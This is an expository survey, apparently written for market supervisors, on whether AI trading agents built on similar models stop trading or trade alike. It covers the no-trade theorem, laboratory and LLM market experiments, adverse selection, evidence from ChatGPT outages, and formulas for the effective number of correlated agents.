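*No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) tested the theory on 86 Princeton students. In each of 20 rounds, the computer paired a seller who owned an asset with a buyer, and gave each a private number from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers. In some sessions, the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused. In others, both named prices at the same time, and they traded at the seller's price if the buyer bid at least that much. The two numbers fixed the asset's value, so neither player had a risk to insure against, and in theory they should never trade.

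They traded in 17 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the version. The article later published under the same title (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011) gives a range of 19 to 35 per cent. Trade was less common when both sides named prices at the same time, although in theory this should not have mattered.

The sellers seem to have ignored the link between a buyer's decision and the buyer's information. This mistake is easiest to see when the asset was worth the average of the two numbers. A seller with a 40 could then avoid any loss by asking for at least 70, the most the asset could be worth. Sellers with a 40 typically asked for about 58. That is more than the asset would be worth with an average buyer, who has a 50 and would make it worth 45, but buyers with high numbers were the most likely to accept. When sellers named the price, they would have gained 14 points on average if every buyer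 had accepted. Instead, they lost about 5 points on each completed sale, and Carrillo and Palfrey found no clear sign that they learned.

*No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008) did find that players learn from experience. It compared markets in which a trade could only move money from one player to the other with markets in which both players earned a bonus for trading. Trade was about equally common in both during the early rounds. Over 30 rounds it fell substantially in the markets without a bonus and held steady in the others, largely because players became more cautious after losing money. Reasoning alone did not lead players to the no-trade result, but experience moved them towards it. If AI agents also need experience to stop trading, they may never stop in a market that resets their memories every day.

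Some trades that look careless could be rational. Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, model traders who share a prior but do not know how skilled they are, and can find out only by trading. Newcomers accept an expected loss on their first trade because those who turn out to be skilled can profit from later newcomers. In the paper's worked example, pairs with opposite signals trade about 36 per cent of the time. This motive should be weak among copies of one model with similar data and prompts, since trading is unlikely to reveal that one copy is more skilled than the rest.

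### AI agents in a prediction market

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents can work out what others know from their trades. The three agents in each team traded an asset that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if no. The answer depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew these odds and the rules, so they had a common prior by design. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model.

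The agents took turns to trade with an automated market maker, which set the price of a Yes share by a formula:

price of Yes = e^(0.01 × Yes shares sold) / (e^(0.01 × Yes shares sold) + e^(0.01 × No shares sold))

If the price is 0.50, buying 110 Yes shares raises it to 0.75. An agent that wants the highest expected profit from its current turn should trade until the price equals its own probability of a yes. The others can then infer its signal from the price. Galanis used four versions of the problem:

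| Version | Asset pays 1 if | Each agent sees | Actual signals | Right price after each agent's first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | its own signal | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | all three are yes | its own signal | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | all three are yes | its own signal | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | the other two signals | yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

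In the very hard version, agents have to learn from a price that does not move. The first agent sees two yeses and cannot tell whether its own signal makes a third, so it sets the price at 0.50. The others can infer that it did not see two noes, because it would then have set the price at 0. The second agent also leaves the price at 0.50. If the third signal were a no, the second agent would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third agent therefore concludes that its own signal is yes. It sees that the other two are also yes, so it knows the asset is worth nothing.

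Galanis measured accuracy by the log error, which is −ln(final price of the correct outcome). A price of 0.90 gives an error of 0.11, a price of 0.50 gives 0.69, and a price of 0.01 gives 4.6. Confident mistakes produce such large errors that a few can dominate the mean. In the first 1,772 markets, which Galanis ran in January 2026, the median error was 0.09 but the mean was 5.2.

In April he ran 576 more markets with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns below give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the asset's true value:

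| Version | Median price of correct outcome, all January teams | Accurate markets, four most capable January teams | Accurate markets, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

The newer models did better except in the very hard version, where 66 per cent of their markets ended close to 0.50. Their markets were confidently wrong less often than those of the January teams as a whole (10 per cent against 30), but were right no more often. Galanis compares this to people, who rarely reason more than two steps about what others know. Developers have released stronger models since April, so a supervisor should rerun the test before relying on that limit.

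This was not a direct test of the no-trade theorem, because the market maker had to accept every order, but the amount of trading is still informative. If every agent had moved the price to the right level on its first turn and then stopped, about 1,110 shares would have traded in an average market. The January markets averaged 1,859, and longer markets had more trading even though the price should have settled after three turns. The April markets averaged 1,105, so the newer agents traded about as much as expected in theory. This was probably in part because they stopped near 0.50 in the very hard version when they should have sold much more, so low trading among capable agents doesn't show that the price is right.

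Half of the configurations let agents post public comments, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. These agents could have solved every version by stating their signals truthfully, but their public comments were on average less than half as long as their private notes. Telling agents in a later round of markets which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the first round did not help either. However, those agents received general findings, not a record of their own losses, which had made the human traders more cautious.

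### Whether equal computing power makes agents trade

In the model that Li and Deng use, players commit to repeating sequences of moves, and those with slightly different computing power can always reach an equilibrium, while those with identical power sometimes cannot. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads–tails and the second repeats heads–tails–tails. Six rounds run through every pairing of their moves:

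| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Second player | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | first | first | second | second | second | first |

Each player wins half the rounds. The first player could instead play tails every round and win four of the six, a gain of one sixth of a win per round. With sequences of lengths n and n + 1, the players can choose them so that this gain shrinks towards zero as n grows, which gives an equilibrium in the limit.

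If both sequences have length n, one player wins at most half the rounds and could win all of them by changing her moves to fit the other's. She could therefore gain at least half a win per round, however large n is.

Li and Deng's model has no asset to exchange. They use the word "trade" because they picture players without an equilibrium endlessly adjusting their strategies, but the model doesn't include this adjustment either, since its players never react to each other.

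Identical computing power also stops mattering under more realistic assumptions. Li and Deng show that if players may use less than their full power, matching pennies has no equilibrium whether or not their power is equal. Real agents can usually choose to do less computation. They can also choose moves at random, as language models do when they sample words. If both players effectively toss a fair coin each round, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the game has an equilibrium however similar they are. An exchange designer therefore has no reason to expect more trading if all agents have the same computing budget than if their budgets differ slightly.

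## List the reasons to trade that remain

Other trade can continue after speculation ends. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, write that people trade because they differ in what they own, in how much risk they will accept or in what they believe. The no-trade theorem covers only differences in belief, so anyone checking whether trade will stop also has to check whether the people the agents trade for differ in what they own and how much risk they will accept.

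### Identical agents with different owners

Suppose two agents run on the same model and read the same data. Both think that a share will pay either $80 or $120 next year, with equal chance. Carla works for the company and owns 1,000 of its shares. David owns none. They dislike risk equally, and each agent values a holding of n shares, in dollars, at

value = 100 × n − 0.01 × n²

The second term is a deduction for risk, which grows with the square of the holding because doubling a holding quadruples its variance. Carla's 1,000 shares are worth $90,000 to her. If she sells 500 of them to David at $90 each, she has $45,000 in cash and shares worth $47,500 to her, so she gains $2,500. David also gains $2,500, because he pays $45,000 for shares that are worth $47,500 to him. Both agents still expect the share to pay $100 on average, and the $10 discount compensates David for taking some of Carla's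 risk.

If both owners had started with 500 shares, their agents would never have traded. The amount of trading done to share risk therefore depends on how much owners differ and how often their circumstances change.

A need for cash works in much the same way. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) represents it by multiplying an asset's expected value by a number specific to each trader. Someone who has just lost a job might have a number of 0.9 and sell a share with an expected value of $100 for anything above $90. Someone who is saving after a promotion might have 1.1 and pay up to $110 for the same share.

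Owners also differ in when they will need their money. An owner who is buying a house next month cannot wait for a share price to recover after a fall, but one who will retire in thirty years can. So even if their agents make the same forecast, one may sell to the other. This requires some owners to want to sell when others want to buy. If nearly all of an app's customers are young savers, most of their agents will be buying, and the sellers will have to come from outside the app.

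Noise traders also keep a market going, but AI may reduce their number. A person who once bought shares on a hunch may now ask an agent, which may advise against it. Random errors in the agents' answers could replace some of the lost noise trading, though an owner who notices the resulting losses has reason to switch the agent off. A broker can roughly estimate how much trade comes from owners' needs by counting the orders that follow a deposit, a withdrawal or a change in an owner's instructions.

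### Why somebody has to profit from information

Information costs money, whether it comes from a visit to a supplier or from an agent's data feed and computing time. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, each trader can pay a fee, c, to learn part of what a risky asset will return. Traders who do not pay can watch the price, and a high price suggests that informed traders have good news. But the price also depends on the asset's supply, which varies at random, so the uninformed traders cannot be sure.

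As more traders pay, the advantage of being informed shrinks. The price gives away more of what they bought, and each of them has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep joining the informed group until the advantage only just covers the fee. At that point, the share of the variation in their information that other people cannot infer from the price is

hidden share = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

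Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can pay to learn, divided by the variance of the part that nobody can learn. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the hidden share is about 10.5 per cent. If AI cuts the fee, c, to a fifth of that level, the hidden share drops to about 2 per cent.

The formula does not include the amount of noise. If noise traders leave, the price becomes easier to interpret, so some informed traders stop paying for information. This continues until the share of information that the price does not reveal returns to its previous level. The number of informed traders approaches zero as noise does.

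Without noise, the model has no equilibrium. If the price revealed everything, traders who paid for information would do no better than those who did not, so nobody would pay. But then the price would reveal nothing, and the first trader to pay would profit. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. Milgrom and Stokey left open the question of why anyone gathers information, and the paradox gives part of the answer, which is that prices are imperfect enough to reward those who do.

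Leaving aside trade that comes from owners' different holdings, trading in the same model shrinks to nothing when either hardly anyone or nearly everyone is informed, because traders then hold almost the same beliefs. A market has running costs, so it may close before trade reaches zero. Cheap AI analysis pushes a market towards the point where everyone is informed. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for one kind of risk preference and bell-shaped uncertainty, but the paradox requires little more than costly information and a price that everyone can see.

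### Better analysis of public data can hide private news

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz's traders can buy only one. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and discover unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses a powerful AI model to find a pattern in public reports. Both may trade at a profit and move the price, but only the visit to the supplier adds a fact that wasn't already public.

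In Shimao's model, all investors see the same public data, and each also has a private clue. How much an investor trades on the clue is

response = β / (γ × v)

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast of the payoff, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. A better AI model predicts more from public data, so the clue adds less and β falls. The forecast is also more certain, so v falls, which encourages larger trades.

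In the following example, which leaves aside what investors learn from the price, the fall in β outweighs the fall in v. Suppose that a payoff is the sum of sales and luck. After a basic analysis of public data, sales have a variance of 1, as do luck and the error in the investor's private clue. Then β is 0.5, v is 1.5 and, if γ is 1, the response is 0.33. A better analysis that halves the variance of sales lowers β to 0.33 and v to 1.33. The response drops to 0.25, so the investor trades a quarter less on her private clue even though she forecasts better.

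Shimao proves that the response falls in this way when an upgrade is first deployed, if private clues are about the same thing that determines the payoff. If the payoff also depends on other things, better analysis may remove enough risk to make investors bolder, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the response rises or falls.

Prices then carry less private news. Shimao measures this by how precisely an observer can separate private news from unrelated buying and selling. In a calculated example, this precision is 2.47 before advanced AI arrives, 2.26 when investors first deploy it and 2.07 after they retrain their models on the new prices, a fall of about 16 per cent. Much of the loss from retraining can come from investors who never upgraded, because they too learn from prices that other investors' AI has changed.

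The same prices can become more useful to people with weak tools, because prices give them some of the benefit of other people's computing. In Shimao's calculations, as advanced AI spreads, the information a price adds to an advanced analysis of public data falls by about 13 per cent, while the information a less capable observer gets from it rises by about 36 per cent.

This reduces the reward for buying better AI, much as in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learned to forecast and trade. As adoption spread within a group that made up 55 per cent of the market, the benefit of upgrading fell by 44 per cent, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units of money. Both values are for a market after six rounds of retraining. The networks kept drifting when they continued to receive fresh data, so a real market might not stay near these values.

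Two further tests use real companies. In the first, Shimao forecast quarterly earnings with a simple statistical model and a richer one, then added the company's share price, market value and latest monthly return to each. Over 58,807 company-quarters, the added data reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60 per cent and the richer model's by 0.14 per cent. In the second, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol received the same anonymised financial accounts for 50 company-quarters, plus a made-up private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When past share returns were included, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6 per cent less in response to the private estimate, and the gap between the models nearly doubled.

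The earnings test supports the idea that prices help weak forecasters most, but it does not show that AI adoption has changed any prices. The language-model test is closer to the mechanism, but it measures forecasts instead of trades, and the two models differ in more than their skill with public data. Together, the tests make the direction of the effect plausible, but they don't establish its size in a real market. A supervisor should not assume that better forecasts by individual agents will give earlier warning of problems that only a few people have noticed.

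The reward also shrinks in theoretical work on reinforcement learners. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, learners that see only prices converge on one strategy even if they start with different settings. As their number grows, each learner's profit falls towards zero. Early adopters can still do well. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that did not. By Shimao's reasoning, that advantage should narrow as other funds adopt it too.

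### When hedgers leave

Trade can also stop while people still need it. Suppose that an asset is worth 0 or 100, with equal chance, and that a share m of customers know which. The rest are hedgers, who are equally likely to need to buy or to sell. A market maker cannot tell the two groups apart, so it breaks even at the selling price, A, at which its losses to informed buyers equal its earnings from hedgers:

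m × (100 − A) = (1 − m) × (A − 50)

This gives A = 50 + 50m. By the same reasoning, the market maker will buy at 50 − 50m, so the spread is 100m. If a tenth of customers are informed, it sells at 55 and buys at 45. A hedger then pays 5 more than the asset's average value when buying and receives 5 less when selling.

Glosten and Milgrom used this kind of model to show that a spread can arise even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit. The problem is called adverse selection because the customers most eager to trade are the ones the market maker most wants to avoid.

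Adverse selection can feed on itself. Take 20 informed customers and 80 hedgers. For 40 of the hedgers, the hedge is worth 8, and for the other 40 it is worth 15:

| Customers still trading | Share informed | Cost to a hedger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 informed, 80 hedgers | 20% | 10 | 40 hedgers leave |
| 20 informed, 40 hedgers | 33% | 16.7 | the other 40 leave |
| 20 informed | 100% | 50 | trade stops |

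With 10 informed customers instead of 20, the cost would start at 5.6 and every hedger would stay. So a modest rise in the number of informed traders can close a market that was working well.

Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed traders in this model may simply be skilled at analysing public information. If thousands of agents can read a company's accounts faster than the market maker can, the share of informed traders may jump whenever a company publishes results. This can happen even if the agents all agree with one another, because their advantage is over the market maker.

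The spread normally narrows again as trading reveals what informed traders know. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, doubling the small share of traders who are insiders roughly doubles the initial spread, but trading then reveals nearly all their information in about a quarter of the time. A spread that widens for a few minutes after an announcement is therefore not a major concern.

A market that has closed completely is harder to revive. Without trades, the market maker gets no new information, so it has no reason to improve its prices until the insiders leave or the news gets out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that giving the market maker some monopoly power and limiting its spread might keep such a market open. The market maker could accept losses on early trades because it would expect to recover them later.

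A supervisor can usually tell whether a lack of trading is harmful by looking at the quotes. If agents agree on a price and their owners have no need to trade, the spread can be narrow even though nobody trades. If adverse selection has driven hedgers away, the spread will be wide, and some of those hedgers will still carry risks they would have paid a fair price to get rid of.

### When every agent wants to sell

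Suppose that in Carla and David's market, every owner now holds 500 shares and the price is $90. Bad news arrives, and all the agents lower their expected payoff per share from $100 to $90. At the old price, holding shares now carries risk with no expected gain, so every agent wants to sell all 500 and none wants to buy. The price has to fall to $80 before they are willing to keep all their shares. It can fall that far in one step, without any trades.

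Now suppose only half the agents accept the news and the rest still expect $100. The price settles at $85, and those who accepted the news each sell 250 shares to those who did not. With more disagreement, there is more trading and the price falls half as much.

Agreement therefore removes both speculative trade and the buyers who would have slowed a fall. This helps if the news is true, because the price reaches its new level at once. But if the news is false, the price is off by $10 instead of $5, and no one in the market is ready to bet on a recovery. If automatic risk rules then force agents to sell as the price falls, losses can go well beyond those from the first drop.

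Some evidence suggests that AI advice already makes markets slightly more one-sided. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading in US shares during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. Retail investors normally have a slight tendency to buy after an overnight price fall and sell after a rise. During outages, this tendency was more than five times as strong. The paper concludes that ChatGPT draws people's attention to the same signals and so discourages them from trading against the crowd. The data do not identify who was using ChatGPT or what they asked it, so this explanation is less certain than the change in behaviour.

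### Trading volume during ChatGPT outages

Outages also give the best evidence on how AI affects volume in real markets, since they remove a tool at times unrelated to share prices. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours each.

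Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the drop. Chong (2026), in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, and Lee (2026), in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6 per cent. The estimate by He for retail investors alone is 5.6 per cent.

The drop appeared only about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade often.

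In 2023 and 2024, AI increased trading. This does not contradict the theory, because these were human investors in a mixed market, and many of the people they traded with were not using ChatGPT. A tool that only some traders have can create differences in belief. The outages were also short, so some investors may have postponed their trades instead of cancelling them. We can't predict from these results what happens when nearly every trader uses the same model.

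Trading volume was higher when ChatGPT was working, but liquidity was no better and trading was slightly more expensive. Cheng and colleagues found that orders moved prices less during ChatGPT outages, and in their 2024 working paper they also reported that quoted spreads fell by 2.5 per cent.

Researchers explain the narrower spreads during outages differently. Cheng and colleagues see fewer informed traders during outages, which would narrow spreads as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts, and they find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. In contrast, He attributes the narrower spreads partly to the return of investors who trade against the crowd, and finds signs that retail selling with ChatGPT's help is an overreaction that later reverses. Both explanations could be true for different investors, since Cheng and colleagues' results are strongest where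 institutions trade and He looks only at retail orders. However, He's evidence of a reversal is statistically weak. The finding that opinions diverge more during outages uses unusual turnover to measure disagreement, so it cannot separately show that disagreement causes trade.

Other studies suggest that the effect changes as more people adopt AI. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) links AI use to more informed trading and lower liquidity. But research described in the University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* found that after ChatGPT's release, informed trading declined in companies whose filings AI can interpret well. This may be because an advantage disappears once enough people have it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* estimates that the gains in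 market efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, and attributes the later decline to errors that users share. Cheng, quoted by Lee, warns that there would "only be one voice in the market" if almost everyone relied on a single tool.

### Markets of identical language models

Laboratory markets come closer to having traders who are all alike. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, gave 20 copies of one language model the same instructions and started each with four shares and 100 units of cash. The copies traded for 30 rounds. In each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. Each share was redeemed for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

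Henning and colleagues ran three such markets for each of six models and compared them with nineteen markets of people. The average price was 14.65 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14.94 with GPT-4o and 31.31 with people, who once paid as much as 102. Most of the models avoided the large bubbles that people created, and copies of one model generally ended with more similar amounts of money than people did.

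In the GPT-3.5 markets, trading almost disappeared towards the end, whereas people usually traded more as the last round approached. The lack of trading matches what theory predicts, but the prices were further from 14 than any other model's, and they rose steadily without ever coming back down. GPT-3.5's forecasts for ten rounds ahead averaged about 25, while the price averaged 16.5, so trading probably fell because almost every copy was holding on to its shares. The price could keep rising without trades because, when no bid met a seller's offer, the market recorded the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as the price.

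The agents seem to have stopped trading because they agreed on something false. As in Galanis's markets, low volume did not mean the price was right.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that each mixed four copies of all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them. The third had a bubble, and its trading volume rose near the end, as it does among people. One market is too few to show that mixing models restores trade, and all six models are much weaker than the ones agents use now.

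A marketplace designer could repeat the experiment with current models in two versions. In the first, every agent's owner would start with the same holdings. In the second, half the owners would start with too many shares and half with too few, like Carla and David. If the agents trade little in the first version and readily in the second, they have stopped speculating but can still serve their owners. If they trade little in both, the designer should look for wide spreads or a shared mistake about the price.

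## Measure how similarly the agents act

Anyone checking a market has to measure similarity from the agents' orders, because a list of the models in use does not show how alike the agents trade. It also helps to know why they trade alike. In herding, traders copy what others appear to be doing, even when their own information suggests otherwise. In a common response, traders act alike because they share a model, data or rules, not because they copy each other.

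A log of trades may not show why agents acted alike. Suppose 200 agents sell the same stock within a minute. They may all have read one headline and drawn the same conclusion, in which case they would have sold even if the exchange had hidden the agents' orders from one another. Or most of them may have sold because they saw the first few selling, in which case hiding the orders would have prevented the rush.

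Agents can place identical orders without copying one another, so herding and common responses need separate tests. To test for herding, an evaluator keeps an agent's own information fixed and changes only what the agent sees other traders do. To test for a common response, the evaluator isolates the agents, gives them all the same inputs and compares their orders.

### Why adding agents stops helping

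Suppose that each agent's demand for a share varies from day to day with variance σ², and that any two agents' demands have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that their demands are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The average demand of N agents then has

variance = (1 − r) × σ² / N + r × σ²

The formula comes from adding up the agents' demands. The variance of the total contains N variances of σ² and N × (N − 1) covariances of r × σ², and averaging the demands divides that variance by N². The term divided by N shrinks as more agents join, because their individual differences cancel out. The other term, r × σ², is the same for any number of agents, so it sets a floor on the variance.

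The effective number of agents is how many fully independent traders would produce the same variation in average demand:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

In the table below, each agent's daily demand has a standard deviation of 100 shares, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the agents' combined demand.

| Correlation | Effective number, 100 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents | Typical net order from 1,000 agents |
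|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,200 shares |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 10,500 shares |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 32,000 shares |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 71,000 shares |

If 1,000 agents correlate at 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent agents, and if they correlate at 0.5, to about two. At 0.1, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds less than one effective agent. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two agents, makes the effective number about nine tenths smaller than the actual 1,000. Under the square-root rule for price impact, increasing the typical net order from 3,200 to 32,000 shares would make the price move about three times as much.

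The effective number leaves out how much the agents trade. Agents that correlate at 0.5 but adjust their holdings only slightly can have a lower floor than agents that correlate at 0.1 and regularly sell everything, so a checker should report the floor as well. Calculating both for bad days alone is also useful, since agents that act differently on quiet days may all react to the same alarming news.

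A small effective number does little harm while the agents' shared view is accurate, as in one set of market simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

### How much several providers help

Kohli extends the formula to a market with several model providers. Each agent's view has a part that is personal to the client, a part that comes from its provider's model, and a part that all the providers' models share. Let h be the personal share of the variation in views, and let c be the share of the rest that is common to all providers. H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is also the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider. With very many agents,

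effective number = 1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H))

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48. Here are the results for different levels of concentration:

| Market for models | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1.7 |
| As concentrated as chatbot use | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| As concentrated as business spending on models | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Very many equal providers | close to 0 | 3.5 |

Perfect competition between providers would raise the effective number only from 2.0 to 3.5, because the models would still share part of their views. Personalisation could raise it to about 6 if h rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and providers stayed as concentrated as they are in chatbot use. A broker that wants more varied trading may therefore gain more from agents that reflect real differences between clients than from offering another model.

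These figures depend heavily on c. Halving c to 0.24 would raise the effective number at the concentration of business spending from 2.7 to 3.7. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' measures of sentiment correlated at 0.78, and language models' return forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. Both findings suggest that c is well above zero, but neither is based on the orders that models place.

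### Whether more capable models act more alike

Ross and colleagues measured trades directly by giving seven language models the same 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

They then split each model's trades into a corrective part and a non-corrective part. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, buying because of the $20 gap is corrective, since it pushes the price towards the share's value. The researchers fitted a line that predicted each model's trades from the gap alone, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted trades as non-corrective. Finally, they calculated how strongly the non-corrective parts correlated between each of the 21 pairs of models.

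Pairs of models with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders, whether capability was measured by a knowledge and reasoning exam or by a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48 to 58 per cent of the variation between pairs, but sharing a provider had no significant effect. The floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would count as about two independent ones.

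The experiment by Ross and colleagues is too small to support their strong conclusion that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated trading. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect six data points, and the test contains less independent evidence than its significance levels imply. A better test would shuffle the seven capability scores among the models many times and count how often chance produces a pattern at least as strong.

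There is even less evidence on providers. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three pairs with the same provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Each pair also contains two different models, such as a small Llama model and a larger, newer one. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to be much more alike.

Part of the correlation may also be a sensible response to the scenarios. Suppose analysts become gloomier while the gap stays the same, and two models both sell. The fitted line ignores analysts' views, so both sales count as non-corrective even if selling was reasonable. More capable models might then correlate more because they use the other inputs more consistently. Refitting the trades on all four inputs would show how much correlation remains. Knowing this matters less for predicting the size of the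 agents' combined orders, since sensible sales also add up, than for predicting whether those orders will push the price away from the share's value.

Averaging five answers also makes models look more alike than they would in a market, where an agent usually acts on one answer. Suppose half the variation in the remainder of a single answer is random, and averages of five answers correlate at 0.48. Single answers would then correlate at about 0.29, and the effective number would be 3.5 instead of 2.1. The floor would not change, because these random differences cancel out in a large group anyway.

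When models give the same wrong answer to an exam question, they clearly share an error rather than a sensible response. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), cited by Ross and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that such agreement increases as models become more capable.

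This makes the link with capability more believable than the seven-model test alone does. However, Kim and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared architectures, and their much larger sample is better suited to detecting that effect, so a checker should still record which model each agent uses. Neither exam study shows how large an order a model would place after making a mistake.

### Language models that ignore the crowd

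Experiments on herding are more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with language models. They tested four models, and all the traders in a given market were copies of the same one. An asset is worth 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The computer then picks one of them to trade, everyone sees the trade, and a market maker adjusts the price.

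In one version, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so traders should always follow their own signals. In the other version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that news has changed the value, so it adjusts the price slowly. Traders with a signal know that the value has changed. After several purchases, even a trader with a bad signal may value the asset above its price, and can then profit by herding.

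A trader who would make the same trade after either signal is ignoring the signal. This counts as herding only if the trade goes with the majority of earlier trades. The 2025 paper did not say how often the professionals herded, but Hansen and Lee (2026) added the figures to an update with the same title:

| Share of decisions | Professionals, news certain | Language models, news certain | Professionals, market maker unsure | Language models, market maker unsure |
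|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| With the crowd (herding) | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The models never herded, and the professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty. Most of the professionals' trades that ignored the signal went against the crowd or came when earlier purchases and sales were equal. Replacing professionals with these models would therefore remove less herding than the totals suggest.

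The models avoided herding largely because they ignored other people's trades. In one market, four purchases and one sale had raised the price to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions in the version with the unsure market maker. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore cause them to herd.

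Ignoring the crowd does not stop agents from responding the same way to the same information. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private signal, and say that reliance on a few models was not their focus. In the version with the unsure market maker, nearly all the traders would have made the same trade if they had all received the same signal. At one point, all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in a market declined to trade on a bad signal at a price of 30 because they valued the asset at exactly 30.

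The clearest shared error appeared when Hansen and Lee changed the signal colours from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then always bought on bad signals and sold on good ones, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as it had with the original colours. If every agent in a market had used the older model, they would have moved the price in the wrong direction without any herding. In a mixed market, other agents could have traded against them. Both models come from Anthropic, so counting providers would not have revealed the difference.

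Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles, but *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to know whether a bubble will arise in a market with language-model agents. A shared overvaluation can cause a bubble without any herding. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment are also much older than the best current ones, so a supervisor should repeat the herding and colour tests on the models that agents now use.

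### Evidence from fund filings

Researchers can check whether AI users already behave more alike by comparing real investment funds. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) classified the brochures of 1,067 US investment advisers, the firms that manage funds, by whether they said they used AI in investment research or decisions. They then compared pairs of funds whose advisers both disclosed AI use with pairs where neither adviser did. The main comparison covered 601 funds from 34 disclosing advisers and 1,422 funds from 168 non-disclosing advisers, and adjusted for fund size and overlapping holdings.

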